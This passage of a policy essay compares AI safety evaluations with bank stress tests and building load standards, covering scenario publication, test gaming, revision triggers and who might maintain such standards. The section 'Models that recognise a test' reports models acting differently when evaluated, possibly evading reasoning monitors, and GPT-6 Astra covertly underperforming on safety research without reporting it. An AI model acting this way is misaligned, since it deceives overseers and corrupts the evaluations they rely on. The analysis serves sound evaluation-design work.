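- The Federal Reserve will be slower to update models that have to go through public review.
- Banks will invest less in judging risks for themselves. If they all rely on the same models, they may all crowd into the same assets.
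- Nobody can make a published model secret again.

The second objection seems especially serious for AI. Developers have the staff and the motive to argue that a scenario is too severe, while the people who would suffer in an epidemic mostly don't know that these scenarios are being written. A version of the fourth objection applies to safeguards, because if every developer built its filters to pass the same few scenarios, a single jailbreak might defeat all of them.

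Barr also quantified the leniency, saying that if the Federal Reserve had used its new models of credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion of capital. According to the proposal, a change to the model that projects banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies partly on estimates from the banks.

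The first test since the proposal does not show whether banks prepare for scenarios they see in advance. The Federal Reserve published the 2026 scenarios for comment in October 2025 and hardly changed them before the test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). In the June test, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Preparation might explain this, but so might the scenario, which Barr had already described as one of the milder ones. The banks also had less reason than usual to game the test because the Federal Reserve had decided to leave their capital buffers unchanged.

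### Ways to publish a scenario and still learn something

The Federal Reserve's stress test rules include a defence against last-minute preparation. Part of the test applies a sudden market shock to whatever a bank holds on one day. Under the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), that day must fall before 1 October. Banks normally learn which day it was by 15 October, the deadline for publishing the proposed scenarios, when it is too late to change what they held on that day. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to deposit a fixed copy of the model and its safeguards before the developer sees that year's tasks. This would not stop slower preparation for a scenario that stays the same from year to year.

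Using several scenarios reduces the benefit of preparing for only one. According to Bao Yilong of the news site Wallstreetcn, the final rules subject banks with large trading books to two market shocks and count the larger loss, so a bank gains little by hedging against only one shock.

A regulator could also publish a long list of scenarios and test only some of them. Suppose it lists ten and picks three at random for each new model. A developer that has protected its model against seven of the ten has a 29% chance of passing, because only 35 of the 120 possible draws avoid the other three. This gives developers a strong reason to prepare for all ten. But a model that is unprotected against one scenario would still pass 70% of the time, whereas a building has to satisfy every load combination in the code. Random selection is therefore better suited to choosing tasks within a scenario than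 to choosing which scenarios to skip.

Evaluators can measure how much of a good result comes from the developer's preparation for the published scenario by also testing equally difficult requests that the developer has never seen. If a filter stops 98% of harmful requests based on the published scenario but only 80% of the unseen ones, the 80% figure is the better guide to how it will perform against attackers.

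Attackers could learn more about a model's weak spots by trying it than by reading the list of scenarios, although a hacker who learned that the standard covered hospitals and power grids might choose a water company instead. The larger risk is probably that developers neglect whatever the regulator leaves off the list. Keeping the details secret, as with the design basis threat, would not prevent that.

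Barr instead proposes to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve has already tried extra scenarios that didn't affect those requirements, including one that combined stagnation with inflation and another in which large non-bank financial firms failed. A bank gains little by gaming a test if the results don't affect how much capital it must hold. AI evaluators could similarly run unpublished scenarios with no consequences for failing, alongside a published list that models must pass, and use the results to decide what to add to the list next.

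### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use, unlike a steel bar, which bends the same way in a laboratory as in a building. When the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's output often stated that it was being evaluated. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

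OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. It writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo again discounted its own results. OpenAI has acknowledged that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try.

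These cases involve tests of alignment, in which a model that knows it is being watched can behave well. In a capability test, the corresponding worry is that a model performs worse than it could. OpenAI found something close to this in November 2026 and described it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not report that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

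That is not the same as hiding a dangerous ability, and the study did not look for hidden weapons skills. But a dangerous capability evaluation is also safety research, often on subjects that would give a model ethical doubts. Astra's coding score was 1.6 times as high under the other framing as under the safety framing, so evaluators who used only the safety framing would have underestimated its ability.

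Evaluators could not have estimated that factor from experience. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which would have implied a factor of 1. Retesting old models to set an elicitation margin works only if new models underperform for the same reasons as old ones.

A small test would probably not have revealed the gap either. With 50 graded items in each framing, 16% and 10% are eight successes and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual significance level, an evaluator would need about 490 items in each framing, and more if the items are related.

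A developer who wants to argue that a model could not do something has to rule out both weak elicitation and the possibility that the model held back. Repeating the test helps little, since a model that holds back in one run is likely to hold back in later runs.

Evaluators have partial remedies for models that hold back on tests. They can give the model the same task in different settings, as OpenAI did, though some tasks look alarming however they are presented, and a model could hold back in every setting. They can also train a copy of the model to succeed at the tasks, which makes it harder for the copy to keep holding back. Bengio and colleagues also suggest removing cues that help a model recognise a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test.

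The tests may also get worse. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. A model that quietly underperforms on safety research could write an easier test than it is able to, and the next model would then pass it.

### A load standard that barely moved

The American load factors of 1980 could stay almost unchanged for two decades because the weight of snow and furniture changed little.

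AI has changed much faster. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If time horizons now double twice as often, the growth factor in a safety margin has to be squared, which raises it from 1.6 to 2.6 for a review every three months.

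Abilities also spread to open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that these models were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, so strong safeguards on a company's own servers delay misuse by only about that long.

Structural engineers face a slower version of this problem because the climate is changing. Suppose a town's snow load has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, and a shift in the climate raises that to 4%. The 50-year load has become a 25-year load, and the chance of exceeding it at least once in fifty years has risen from 64% to 87%. Engineers who calculate the load from old weather records will underestimate the change, because most of the measurements predate it. A committee can correct the snow-load map for new buildings, but existing buildings keep their old strength unless someone pays to reinforce them.

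Recent editions of the American load standard came out six years apart, in 2010, 2016 and 2022. At the pace METR measured before the speed-up, one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would double more than 16 times between editions, if such growth could continue that long.

The risk of leaving a test unchanged is well documented in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, a federal regulator applied a stress test to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American housing finance. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator had left its model of mortgage defaults unchanged for almost a decade, and that its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices. With a better model and a harsher scenario, the test would have shown, almost two years before the government took control of the companies, that they had too little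 capital.

Another flaw was that the test looked ten years ahead but counted only the loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. In 2002, Congress's General Accounting Office had advised against including future loans because any estimate of them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving them out amounted to estimating that they would cause no losses. An AI evaluator who ignores future improvements because they are hard to predict makes the same mistake.

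### Dates, triggers and expiry

A regulator can design part of a scenario to adjust without a revision. In the American bank test, unemployment must peak at 10% or more, so the scenario has to include a rise of at least six percentage points if unemployment starts at 4%, but at least three if it starts at 7%. This makes the test hardest when times are good and banks are most likely to be careless. An AI scenario adjusts similarly if the attacker gets the best open-weight model available on the day of the test, rather than a named model that will soon be obsolete.

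People have to revise other parts of a scenario, such as the target or the attacker's skills, and a standard can prompt them to do so in several ways.

**Fixed revision dates** let a review start without anyone having to admit that something has gone wrong. The Federal Reserve's proposal sets 15 October for draft scenarios, followed by at least 30 days for comments, and 15 February for most of the final ones. Those four months are almost as long as METR's doubling time, so an AI committee with the same calendar could adopt a scenario that was already out of date.

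Trigger events are important changes that start a review. Under the Federal Reserve's version, it would have to invite comments on a change to its models that could move any bank's capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1. An AI standard could require a review if a new way of running agents raised any recent model's result by a fifth, if an open-weight model passed a certain score, or if a serious attack matched none of the scenarios. Somebody has to notice the event, though, and a company that would lose from a review has little reason to report it.

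An expiry date cancels an old verdict unless someone renews it. This changes who benefits from delay. Without one, a developer that dislikes a proposed scenario gains by arguing about it for as long as possible, because the old approval stays in force. The regulator can work out the date from the margin that is left:

days until expiry = doubling time × log₂(limit / adjusted result)

In the example from the section on safety margins, a model managed 10-hour tasks against a limit of 40 hours. The factors for elicitation and transfer raise its result to 22.5 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, a verdict that covers the developer's new models should expire after 109 days. At twice the pace, it should expire after 54. (A verdict on a single released model could last longer.)

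Expiry has drawbacks too. If renewals are due every two months, evaluators may start approving them without much thought. And when approval for an open-weight model expires, nobody can recall the released weights.

The three methods make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Fixed dates catch slow changes that set off no trigger, triggers catch sudden changes between those dates, and expiry limits the damage if the committee does nothing.

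### Who wrote the load standard

A committee known as A58 revised the American load standard, and by the 1970s a neutral host, the National Bureau of Standards, was running its secretariat. Government work on the subject went back to 1924, when a Commerce Department committee published a report on minimum live loads. A58's members worked by voluntary consensus, so the standard became binding only where building codes and other rules referred to it.

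The committee solved a problem that AI developers also have. In the 1970s, separate groups were writing new design rules for steel, concrete and other materials. NIST recounts that each might have developed its own loads, and that these would have been incompatible in practice because most buildings mix materials. Leaders of the profession agreed that the loads should be the same whatever a building was made of. They split the basic requirement in two:

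factored loads < factored strength

The load committee wrote the left side for all materials, and specialists in each material wrote their own right side. AI evaluators could divide the work the same way. One body would define the attacker and the harm to prevent. Specialists in chat assistants, autonomous agents or open-weight models would then decide how to show that their kind of system withstands that attacker.

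Ellingwood agreed to lead the revision in 1978 and brought three other experts to the Bureau in the summer of 1979. Their report appeared in June 1980. The work went quickly because it drew on years of research into live loads, snow and wind, much of it done at the Bureau. The standard still took another two years to include the results.

Ellingwood thinks the project would probably have failed under any other host, because engineers saw the Bureau as representing the whole profession rather than a special interest. He is not a detached judge, since he led the project and wrote this account for the Bureau's successor. But his view is plausible, because the concrete industry might have objected to load factors written by the steel industry.

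### Candidates to revise an AI list

As of December 2026, no organisation has everything the Bureau had. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Companies that follow the European code of practice report to it, so it can see which have chosen unusually mild scenarios. But the two-year review cycle suggested for the code is far too slow for updating the scenarios.

National AI institutes have more experience running tests, and those in the ten-member international network have already agreed on testing guidance. But Britain's AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, and most leading developers are American.

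Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The promises carry out a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such standards need not contain any scenarios, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without checking whether it tested against a strong enough attacker. But auditors will need criteria to audit against, and a common list of scenarios would be a natural addition.

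Congress has three major proposals before it, none of them law, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
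| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would grow about 18-fold before then. Any scenarios written into the bill would be out of date by the time the measures started, so Congress would do better to name the body that maintains the list and say how often it must act. The Commerce Department also houses NIST, the Bureau's successor, which could host such a committee without being the regulator.

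The history of the load standard suggests that one organisation doesn't need to both write the scenarios and enforce them. The A58 committee had no power to stop a building project, but it wrote a text that others found good enough to adopt. National institutes could write the scenarios together, and the AI Office and an American regulator could then require companies to use them. The institutes would have to be independent of the developers whose models they test, which is difficult while they depend on those developers for access.

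### The records such a committee would need

In the decade before the new load factors, the Bureau's engineers also took part in studies of earthquakes in California, Nicaragua and Japan, and of the storms that struck the American Gulf Coast in 1969 and the Australian city of Darwin in 1974. Their findings on weaknesses in the existing codes went to the organisation that ran the load committee.

AI has no comparable arrangement. Most public information about the break-in at Hugging Face and the failures during AISI's tests comes from the organisations involved. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and better evidence of how much models help would-be attackers.

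The worst incidents will always be too rare to calibrate anything. Suppose capable models have been in use for three years and nobody has used one to cause a catastrophe. That shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred years would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

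The Federal Reserve also has very few severe events to work from. When it chose how far foreign economies should fall in its scenario, it considered several past crises, then based the figures on the 2007–09 crisis alone and allowed a range around them. A committee for AI would not have even one such event.

Incident reporting would have to draw on lesser attacks and near misses, much as engineers use ordinary winters to estimate rare snowfalls. Each report would need to describe the attacker and the harm in the same terms as a reference scenario. It should also record which steps the model helped with and whether the attacker could have done them without it, though investigators will often have to guess at the second.

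A committee needs counts of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. That shows the safeguards were weak, but a committee could not calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. Ten successful attacks on hospitals would be a success rate of 50% if there had been 20 attempts, but 0.05% if there had been 20,000. Developers hold much of this information in their logs, and they could report the totals without naming users or describing methods.

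Controlled trials can fill some of the gaps, because researchers know how many people tried and what help they had. But a large trial goes out of date quickly. Stronger models were already available by the time the laboratory study with 153 novices appeared. Smaller trials at regular intervals would be more useful for calibration if each one included the same old model as well as the newest. If participants using the old model did better than those in the previous trial, researchers would know that the people or the tasks had changed, and could correct the new model's result.
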